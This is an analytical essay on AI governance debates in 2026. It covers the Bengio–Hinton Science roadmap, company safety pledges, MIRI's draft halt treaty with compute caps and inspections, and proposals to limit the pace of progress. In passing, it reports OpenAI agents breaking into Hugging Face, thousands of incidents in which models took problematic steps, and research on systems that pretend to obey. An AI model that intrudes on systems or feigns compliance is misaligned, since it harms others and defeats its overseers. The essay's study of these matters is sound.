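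This reply is good, but the *Science* paper could support it more firmly. Bengio and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that their *plans* keep risks within acceptable limits, which implies that a developer must make its case before it acts. However, they tie the power to halt development to "worrying capabilities". A regulator with only that power would first have to find evidence of danger, which tests may fail to provide. A law would have to state explicitly that the lack of a convincing safety case is enough to stop a project.

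The rule also depends on how often the regulator makes mistakes. Suppose developers submit ten unsound safety cases, and the regulator has a 90% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others. It then has only a 35% chance of rejecting all ten. To have a 95% chance of rejecting them all, it would need about a 99.5% chance of rejecting each one. A regulator that faces confident companies and a government worried about foreign competition could easily do worse.

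If safety research fails, Bengio and colleagues say that "extreme governance measures" would be needed to prevent companies from cutting corners. They do not say what those measures are, who would decide that research had failed, or by what date. Anyone who expects the research to fail has good reason to want those answers now. This is the most serious gap that halt advocates identify in the paper, because a government could follow all the paper's other advice and still have no agreed point at which to stop.

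### Promises under competition

Halt advocates expect companies to abandon burdensome promises when a rival catches up, and Anthropic is their best example. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped this pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

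The condition means the promise doesn't apply in a close race, when it would matter most. If two companies follow this policy and neither has a significant lead, neither has to pause, however worried both may be. Anthropic later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). So the company can still choose to pause without the pledge, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

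The White House accord is an even weaker constraint. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control, in which companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee reviews the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the text creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and exactly what they must test.

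Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with binding agreements its writer negotiated for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Companies in those agreements promise that they "will" do something, while companies in the accord "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls and use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. The writer adds that the accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons for pushing ahead. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* notes that the wording leaves room for some provisions to become law later.

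OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against the halt advocates. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* contains an if-then commitment. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines that level partly by whether a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

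On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. Axios reported that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked its further measures to Astra and to the Hugging Face break-in. It had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had also moved resources towards safety. Sam Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

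| OpenAI's step in 2026 | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Hold on its largest planned training run | That run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Permanently, though the underlying model remains in use |

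OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time for its business, announcing the decision one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. A company that always put competition first would probably have released the model, so the record rules out the simplest version of the halt advocates' premise.

But the pauses were short, and OpenAI alone decided when they ended. The two general pauses lasted 25 days in total. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI started to release Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it had first warned about the model. By then, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and limited access to the most powerful cyber functions. Bulgaria's 24 Chasa reported in *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI will build future GPT-6 models on the same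 base as the cancelled one, so the cancellation did not end that line of development. Under the framework, the company's leaders can also reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

The pause may have been genuine despite being short, because its purpose was to repair defences and the repairs may have taken 11 days. But outsiders could not confirm that the work was done. Halt advocates also do not have to show that every company breaks its word, because good conduct by some companies is not enough if one careless rival could cause a catastrophe.

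Bengio and colleagues accept this too. They want company commitments only "to bridge the time until regulations are complete", with independent scrutiny of those commitments. The halt advocates' complaint about voluntary promises is therefore largely right about the White House accord and Anthropic's policy, but it applies to the legal powers that the *Science* paper proposes only until governments adopt them.

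### A rule that takes a year

AI could advance a long way during that delay. Suppose the capability that a rule is meant to govern doubles every four months, and the rule takes a year to have any effect. The capability would double three times in that year, making it eight times what it was when legislators began. If the capability is the length of task that an AI system can complete, and it starts at 16 hours of skilled human work, it would reach 128 hours by the end of the year, or a little over three working weeks.

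Other assumptions give very different results:

| Doubling time | Growth during a one-month delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 2 times | 4 times |

The four-month figure has some support. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time on METR's tests was doubling every 4.2 months. A year is also not an unusually long delay, since the EU's powers over general-purpose models began two years after it adopted its AI Act.

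The example assumes that growth continues at the same rate, companies do not slow down while they wait for the rule, and legislators write it for the systems that exist at the time and never adjust it. It also assumes that the chosen measure is relevant to the danger. A system that can work eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. It might be hardly more dangerous, or much more so if the longer tasks include a harmful one, such as planning an entire cyberattack.

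The automatic requirements that Bengio and colleagues propose would shorten the delay. If the law and the agency already exist, the only delay left is the time needed to notice that a model has passed a milestone and to act. If that takes one month and the capability doubles every four months, the capability grows by about a fifth instead of eightfold. On this view, the example is a reason to pass the law early, with milestones set well below the dangerous level.

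Automatic rules still depend on tests that detect the milestone, and governments need time to create the agency. Bengio and colleagues called for fast-acting institutions in May 2024. By October 2026, the United States still had no comparable federal law on the most capable models. If the relevant capability had doubled every four months between those dates, it would have grown more than a hundredfold.

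An international halt would also take time to negotiate. On the same assumptions, the capability would grow eightfold with each year of talks, unless governments first agreed to stop development while they talked.

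## Would a global halt do better?

Even if governments cannot make superhuman AI safe step by step, a halt is better only if they can enforce it and enforcing it is less dangerous than the development it stops. MIRI's governance researchers have drafted a treaty to show how a halt could work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend the treaty mainly by comparing it with a race to superintelligence. They also reject regulation and licensing as a general approach, but do not address the *Science* paper's measures one by one.

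Whether a halt would do better depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unregulated race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A halt that holds cuts this to 1%, while a halt that breaks down raises it to 15% because development continues in secret. In either case, trying to enforce the halt adds two percentage points because it risks war. The halt is then safer than the race if it has more than a 50% chance of holding. But if regulation alone would cut the risk to 6%, the halt needs about a 79% chance of holding to be safer than regulation. Halt advocates would dispute the 6%, since they doubt that regulation can make superhuman AI much safer.

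### Halts, bans, pauses and pace limits

A pause stops development for a set time, such as the six months or more proposed in the March 2023 letter. A halt lasts as long as the danger does. A conditional ban forbids one kind of system until stated conditions hold. A limit on pace lets development continue, but more slowly.

The best-known conditional ban is the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and strong support from the public, according to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry, Steve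 Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures.

Both conditions have to hold, so public enthusiasm alone could not lift the ban. At the time, the public seemed to favour a ban. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. The scientific condition is harder to apply. If 80% of researchers thought a method was safe and Hinton did not, it would be unclear from the text whether that was a broad consensus. It is also unclear when a company has started to develop superintelligence, since its next model may only be somewhat better than its last.

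A proposal in Time for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty is more exact. A company could build a more general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, say, 0.002% a year, which is the limit people accept for nuclear reactors, according to the proposal. The limit would apply to each model separately, so fifty models at the limit would together carry a risk of about 0.1% a year, or 2% over twenty years. No current test can show that a risk is as small as 0.002%, so for now the treaty would in effect ban any system that might plausibly escape control.

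ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would first pass laws against it, then set up international institutions to keep the situation stable. After that, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and build powerful AI that people can control.

The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026 would slow AI development instead of halting it. Under a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, companies in several countries would continue to scale up, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the project's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence arrives in 2040, as Rodriguez and Cox explain.

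### What MIRI's draft would forbid

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft's fifteen articles as an example of a possible agreement. The central rule concerns the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Scher and colleagues count this in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
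| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions such as self-driving cars and medical technology |

Developers already train models with more compute than the upper limit would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the cap low because they do not know how much training compute would make a model dangerous.

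To check compliance, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, owners would have 120 days to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller clusters could stay where they are, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of under 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track, because the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the processors.

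### Three years under a fixed cap

A fixed cap on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third of its previous amount each year. After three years, reaching the same level would take 1/27 of the computation. A training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A model that now takes two years to train on 16 unmonitored H100s would take 27 days.

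Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate for their September 2026 paper, in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. The cap would then weaken much faster:

| Rate of improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold each year | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 40 times | 256 times |

Governments could lower the cap to match, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Even at the slower rate, the limit of 16 H100s would fall to about 0.6 of one H100 after three years, so inspectors would have to track single chips. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor those.

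Besides capping computation, the draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Developers whose training runs need approval could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body would test their models to see whether efficiency was still improving. If it was, the head of that body could immediately lower the cap for 30 days, and the change would last longer only if the American and Chinese governments both agreed.

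Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

Enforcing a research ban would require monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. But they concede that a handful of researchers using ordinary computers to look for a different route to machine intelligence would be harder to detect.

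AI systems that do research create another gap. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Anthropic says its models now do about a quarter of its research and development. The draft would let owners keep running existing models, so inspectors would now have to check whether those models were doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks are much harder than spotting a new training run, and that delay could make them impossible.

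### Cheating and enforcement

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, a reply to the Superintelligence Statement, argues that if governments outlaw superintelligence, "only outlaws will develop it". It proposes that well-intentioned developers build a good superintelligence that can stop bad ones. This assumes that somebody knows how to build a good one, which halt advocates deny. But the worry about outlaws is reasonable. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

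Yudkowsky and Soares expect that some governments might refuse to join a halt. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a ban needs monitoring and strict enforcement, and they cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. The nuclear treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea withdrew and built one. A nuclear treaty can still be useful after four failures, but a single failure of a halt would be enough to kill everyone if halt advocates are right about superintelligence.

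Halt advocates reply that cheating makes no sense, because the cheater would die too. This would deter only leaders who believe it. A president who thinks his own scientists can control a superintelligence will see a chance to gain a permanent advantage over every rival, and will suspect other presidents of thinking the same.

The draft is meant to make cheating easy to detect. It offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But every surprise inspection needs the agreement of the treaty's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own data centres, though each country could still rely on its own spies and satellites. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this case directly.

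Under the draft, a government that found strong evidence of a violation would normally try measures such as sanctions first. As a last resort, it could sabotage computers or bomb a data centre, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States and China do. If a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia were bombed, a promise not to retaliate might not hold. The threat is therefore most credible against countries without nuclear weapons, which are the least likely to be ahead in AI.

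### The power of the enforcers

The treaty would give its enforcers power over much more than superintelligence. Inspectors could see developers' training code and data, track researchers' careers, and refuse permission for training runs. The United States and China could also amend the treaty for everyone, because amendments take effect once the executive council agrees, and other countries can only make recommendations. Countries such as India and France would give up the right to train large models under rules that those two countries could later change.

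Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If LeCun is right that language models cannot lead to it, the world would accept the inspectors and get little protection in return. *A Narrow Path* says the response should be coordinated instead of "unilaterally imposed". That is a sensible aim, but everyone else could still feel that an agreement between two superpowers had been imposed on them.

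### What people would lose

A halt would also delay benefits. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other technologies by years or decades. If a ten-year halt delayed treatments that would save a million lives a year, ten million more people would die. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by an eighth of a percentage point would save the same number on average. Someone who thinks a halt would lower the risk by a full percentage point should therefore expect it to save eight times as many lives as the delay would lose, while someone who puts the risk near zero, as LeCun does, should expect it to save almost none.

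Halt advocates would try to keep the loss smaller than this. MIRI's draft permits research on specific applications such as drug discovery, and the treaty proposed in Time would also allow such systems. However, narrow systems may not find as many cures as general ones. A slowdown may sacrifice fewer benefits than a halt. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the economy still grows extremely fast during the slowdown, according to Rodriguez and Cox, but the scenario assumes this growth and is not evidence for it.

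### Jet engines in 1920

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called for an international treaty in June 2026. LeCun thinks such proposals come far too early and compares them to banning jet engines in 1920. Frank Whittle patented his jet engine in 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939. A legislator in 1920 would not have known what to ban or what safety rules to write, and a lasting ban might have stopped people from finding out.

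The analogy is a fairly good criticism of the details of MIRI's draft. The draft's cap is designed for language models and similar systems, which need enormous amounts of computation. If superintelligence requires a different design, the cap could block useful language models and miss the dangerous system. Scher and colleagues admit that other designs would probably need much less computation and could defeat the agreement. They would let the treaty's technical body restrict research on those designs too, which could include the world models that LeCun's company is trying to build.

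The analogy is weaker as a reason to do nothing. Nobody in 1920 was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on jet engines, whereas several companies now say they are trying to build superintelligence. And a failed jet engine could not have threatened humanity.

Scher and colleagues argue that a later halt would be harder to enforce, because there would be more chips in more places and perhaps secret government data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who runs it, instead of only stopping the training of new ones. Halting too early wastes benefits, but a halt that comes too late may not work at all, so there is good reason to develop the means of verification now, even for someone who agrees with LeCun that a ban would be premature.

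### Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In late September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. As long as that is his policy, the United States will not sign anything like MIRI's draft.

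The two governments have started to talk, though. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Their next exchange is due by November. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). An agreement to talk does not limit anyone's training runs, and it is not evidence that China would accept a halt.

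It does resemble the early stages of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. The two countries first make a joint declaration and begin to track chips. They then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and give notice of large training runs. Arms control has often developed this way, but many early talks also failed.

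### Pace limits in the September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues suggest limits on the pace of progress and tools to verify that countries keep to them. Infocom explains that these tools should let each side hold back without fear of falling behind.

Such limits do not meet the halt advocates' demand. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when some capability reaches 64 times its present level, which takes six doublings. If the capability doubles every four months, it reaches that level in two years, and a limit of one doubling a year would extend this to six. The four extra years are very valuable if researchers can solve the safety problem in that time. Otherwise, the limit only postpones the danger, while a halt would keep the capability below that level for as long as governments enforced it.

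A pace limit also faces most of the same enforcement problems. Each government would need to trust that its rivals were not secretly going faster. Checking would be harder in one respect. Under MIRI's draft, any unauthorised training run above the cap is a violation, but a limit on capabilities would require inspectors to judge how capable a new model will be, which nobody can do reliably before training. Governments could limit computation instead, but that limit would weaken as algorithms improved unless they also restricted research. Developers would also keep their largest data centres and research teams, so a government that broke the agreement could quickly return to full speed.

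Chan and colleagues' approach also carries a danger of conflict. They warn that a country expecting a rival to gain a decisive lead may threaten to strike first, and they want governments to decide whether and how to deter a rival from scaling up automated research.

Pace limits would give up fewer benefits than a halt, and governments that refuse to stop might still agree to slow down, especially if the limit applied only once AI systems did most AI research. A limit that governments adopt would reduce the risk more than a stricter treaty that nobody signs. Most of the tools for verifying a limit, such as ways to track where chips are and what they are used for, would also be needed for a halt.

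Chan and colleagues' proposal is more feasible in 2026, but MIRI's would offer more protection if its treaty could hold. Governments could combine the two in stages, starting with reporting and verification, then limiting the pace of development, and stopping it if safety research failed to keep up. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as failure, and Chan and colleagues do not propose a test for it.

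## What the authors changed and what they kept

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors left the same gap in the 2024 *Science* paper, so halt advocates have gained nothing on that point. The documents changed in other ways, but criticism did not necessarily cause those changes. Skeptics, AI ethics researchers and halt advocates have objected almost continuously since March 2023, so nearly every later revision comes after an objection.

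Authors who meet an objection can argue against it, change their text or say nothing. A changed text is good evidence that criticism worked only if four things are true:

1. Earlier editions lacked the passage.
2. The critics spoke first.
3. The authors credit them, or at least give no other reason.
4. No new event or research explains the change better.

### Seven documents compared

The table includes the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. They are evidence reviews, not roadmaps, but Bengio chaired both.

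| Document | Present harms | Stated uncertainty | Company accountability | Power to stop development | Company-affiliated authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, October 2023 | Named, but no research area of their own | Unknown how long missing abilities will take | Liability for foreseeable harm | Governments must be ready to pause it | None, by one author's account |
| *Science*, May 2024 | Adds research on bias and resilience | Adds "a lack of consensus" on how risks arise | Adds safety cases and outside auditors | Governments must be ready to halt it | None listed; three declared ties to frontier developers |
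| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Part of research on AI's effects | Lists open problems | Not a policy document | Not a policy document | Company staff contributed |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Nine priorities on abuse imagery and harm to users | Science does not adequately cover some severe risks | Calls for stronger accountability, without a plan | Not a policy document | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others contributed |
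| Safety Report, 2025 | Sections on bias, privacy and the environment | An "evidence dilemma" | Describes options | No recommendation | Companies commented on drafts |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Scams, abuse imagery and jobs; no sections on bias, privacy or the environment | Keeps the dilemma | Describes options | No recommendation | Companies commented on drafts |
| September 2026 paper | Mainly jobs and unlawful uses of AI | Four obstacles to an explosion; "mixed" evidence | Reporting and auditors, but no liability | Governments should consider options to pause some work | Four list a company; a fifth reportedly works for one |

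The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has fewer sections on present harms than the 2025 edition, a move away from what AI ethics researchers wanted. The 2025 edition accepts part of the skeptics' case about uncertainty, describing an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Some risks appear suddenly, as when student cheating with AI went from negligible to widespread within a year, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. But a government that acts early may be responding to a false alarm.

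These changes do not necessarily reflect changes in the views of Bengio, the report's chair. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published an interim edition in 2024 with a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of its chair, its individual writers or the governments that supported it.

### From the preprint to *Science*

The preprint had 24 authors, and Trevor Darrell joined them for the *Science* version. They kept most of the preprint's requests, including a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use, whistleblower protection, incident reports and if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues had also asked regulators to spare small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy. That request came before the criticism of SB 1047 and Sacks's attack on Anthropic, so it cannot have been a concession to either.

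The list of research areas changed the most. The preprint had five: oversight and honesty, robustness, interpretability, risk evaluation, and faults seen only in theory so far, such as a system that pretends to obey. The *Science* version has nine, and the additions include bias and resilience.

Of the changes, the addition of work on bias is the most likely to have been prompted by AI ethics researchers. The preprint's list did not include it, the critics had spoken before it was added, and no event between October 2023 and May 2024 obviously explains it. The authors also added references to Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, on how software is used to profile and punish poor people, and to a paper on the social effects of generative AI co-written by Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". They do not say why they added the research area. A referee at *Science*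 may have asked for it, or the authors may simply have had time to fill a gap.

The *Science* version adds safety cases, which do not appear in the preprint's main text. The authors' own research explains this addition better than outside criticism does. In March 2024 David Krueger, one of the authors, co-wrote a paper on how developers could use safety cases for advanced AI, and the *Science* version cites it.

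Bengio and colleagues also replaced the power to "pause" development with a power to "halt" it, extended that power to the release of systems, and added limits on AI systems' autonomy. Halt advocates might welcome the stronger verb, but in both versions use of the power depends on "worrying capabilities". The authors credit nobody for the new wording.

A later example suggests caution about inferring a change of position from a single word. In the September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest options to "pause" particular AI research workloads. In a summary on GovAI's website, they describe an option to "shut them down". They published both on the same day, so the difference cannot show that they had changed their minds.

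### A rebuttal in the first version

Bengio and colleagues had already written the *Science* paper's sentence that present and future harms are "not a question of either/or" in October 2023, so it was not a late concession to AI ethics researchers. The DAIR statement had come out almost seven months earlier, and the editorial in *Nature* four months earlier. They support the sentence by citing Brauner and Chan's article in TIME, which was a reply to the distraction charge.

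This is the clearest sign of the critics' influence in either version, since the authors would have had little reason to deny an either/or choice that nobody had proposed. However, they rebutted the objection without giving present harms a research area in that version.

The preprint also uses AI ethics research to support its demands. For model registration, incident reporting and other ways to give governments insight into AI, it cites a brief by the AI Now Institute. It also cites *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Mitchell, Gebru and others on how developers should document their models. AI ethics researchers therefore influenced the roadmap as sources from the start, even though the authors did not credit these researchers' criticism.

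### Resilience in the Singapore Consensus

Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience the fourth main area of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for resilience in an April 2025 essay, early enough to have influenced the change. But the idea was already in the *Science* paper a year before their essay, and the 2025 Consensus treated it as a topic within its area on control. The new chapter gives resilience more prominence and also includes work on monitoring AI systems after release and identifying AI agents.

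Casper and Mindermann give a different reason for the change, writing that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They report that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, that AI-made sexual abuse material had spread, and that chatbots had been involved in suicides. They present their priorities on abuse imagery and mental health as responses to such events. Narayanan and Kapoor may have made them more willing to draw that conclusion, but there is no evidence of this in Casper and Mindermann's explanation.

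Critics who took part could also influence the Consensus by commenting on drafts. The organisers sent these to all participants and revised the text after several rounds of written and in-person comments. Besides Rumman Chowdhury and Sophie Toura, the contributors include Sara Hooker, who later criticised the call to slow down AI. The published document does not attribute changes to individual comments, so readers cannot tell whether any of the three changed the text.

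### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In the preprint, Bengio and colleagues gave the feedback loop between AI and AI research little space. They wrote that AI progress "also enables faster progress", with no list of reasons why it might not. Chan and colleagues name four obstacles in September 2026:

- New ideas may become harder to find.
- Researchers may run short of computing power or data.
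- Some research tasks may resist automation.
- Some steps, such as long training runs, may simply take time.

They concede a good deal under these headings. The central estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, are all above 1, but the ranges around two of the three extend below it:

| Subfield | 90% range for *r* | Could progress fade? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.73 to 2.09 | Yes |
| Second | 0.38 to 2.71 | Yes |
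| Third | 1.07 to 3.21 | Not within this range |

At the average of the central estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before.

The estimates may also be too high. They come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues also cite a study implying that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they call the evidence on whether experiments must grow that way unclear. They expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace, although AI systems could learn from data they generate themselves.

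Skeptics such as Thorstad had questioned the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion well before this paper, but Chan and colleagues do not cite Thorstad, LeCun or *AI as Normal Technology*. They thank Anson Ho, who co-wrote the estimates of *r*, and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the study on computing power. Two of the authors, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, had published a model in July 2026 that dealt with hard-to-automate tasks. The doubts in the paper probably came from research the authors and their colleagues were already doing rather than from outside critics.

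Chan and colleagues cite a paper that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote on the reliability of AI agents as one of their sources for the weaknesses of present systems. They use the paper's measurements but do not discuss the two critics' broader argument that AI will change society slowly.

The list of obstacles is therefore new among the roadmaps, but it doesn't really correct an earlier one. The September 2026 paper is a separate work on a narrower subject, and most of its authors had not worked on the *Science* paper.

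### Limits on pace

In the preprint, the authors wanted governments to be able to pause development. In *Science*, they added requirements that tighten when AI systems reach capability milestones. Neither version includes a limit on how fast capabilities may grow.

Halt advocates had demanded restraint for years, but other events could explain the timing of the proposal at least as well. Chan and colleagues cite two from July 2026: the AI Futures Project published its plan for a slowdown, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei called for pacing progress 16 days before their paper appeared, although they may have finished the proposal by then. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, adds that Axios had just revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators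 would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 report on tools to verify international agreements, whose authors include Aaron Scher, a halt advocate and the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty. They do not cite the treaty or credit Scher with the idea of a pace limit.

Chan and colleagues are also less forceful than Bengio and colleagues, because they mostly ask policymakers only to consider their options. The new authors do not explain this choice. They may have wanted to leave trade-offs to elected governments, or the 22 of them may have been unable to agree on anything firmer.

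### More authors from companies

After the preprint came out, one of its authors wrote in an online comment that there had been "no participation from industry". This was an overstatement, because Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye was also an author.

Four of the September 2026 paper's 22 authors list an affiliation with a leading AI company. Stan cites a Wall Street Journal report that a fifth, Dawn Song, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, though the title page gives only her post at the University of California, Berkeley. Counting her, five authors (23%) are affiliated with such companies.

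Critics who worry about regulatory capture would have wanted the opposite. Company scientists can see how automated their laboratories are. That is a good reason to include them in a paper on the subject, but it also makes full disclosure more important. If Song held her reported role at Meta when the paper appeared, the title page should have listed it.

The newer paper omits several of the *Science* paper's demands, including liability, licences, whistleblower protection and a third of research budgets for safety. The company authors may have softened the text, or the paper's narrower subject may explain the omissions. Liability in particular may have seemed to belong in a broader plan. Nobody has published drafts that would show why the demands were left out.

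### What Bengio and Hinton have said since

Unlike Bengio, Hinton did not sign the pause letter of March 2023. He explained that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China would carry on. In October 2025 both signed the Superintelligence Statement, as did their *Science* co-authors Stuart Russell and Yuval Noah Harari.

Hinton moved closer to the halt advocates in public, but he had not necessarily changed his mind about the earlier letter. That letter asked for an immediate pause, whereas the statement concerns systems nobody has built yet. Russell said the statement was a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. On that reading, it is close to the *Science* paper's rule that developers must show their systems are safe.

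Eleven months later, Bengio and Hinton put their names to the September 2026 paper, which contains no such prohibition. Each man's signature on the one-sentence demand is better evidence of his views on a halt than a paper that had to satisfy 21 other people.

Hinton has also changed how he talks about present harms. In a May 2023 interview, he said the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues were not as "existentially serious" as the possibility of AI taking over. In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, he began with divisive echo chambers, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments and phishing attacks before turning to weapons and superintelligence. He also warned that companies driven by short-term profits would not put safety first. The speech is closer to Gebru's position, but he did not credit her, and he may have chosen his examples to suit a general audience.

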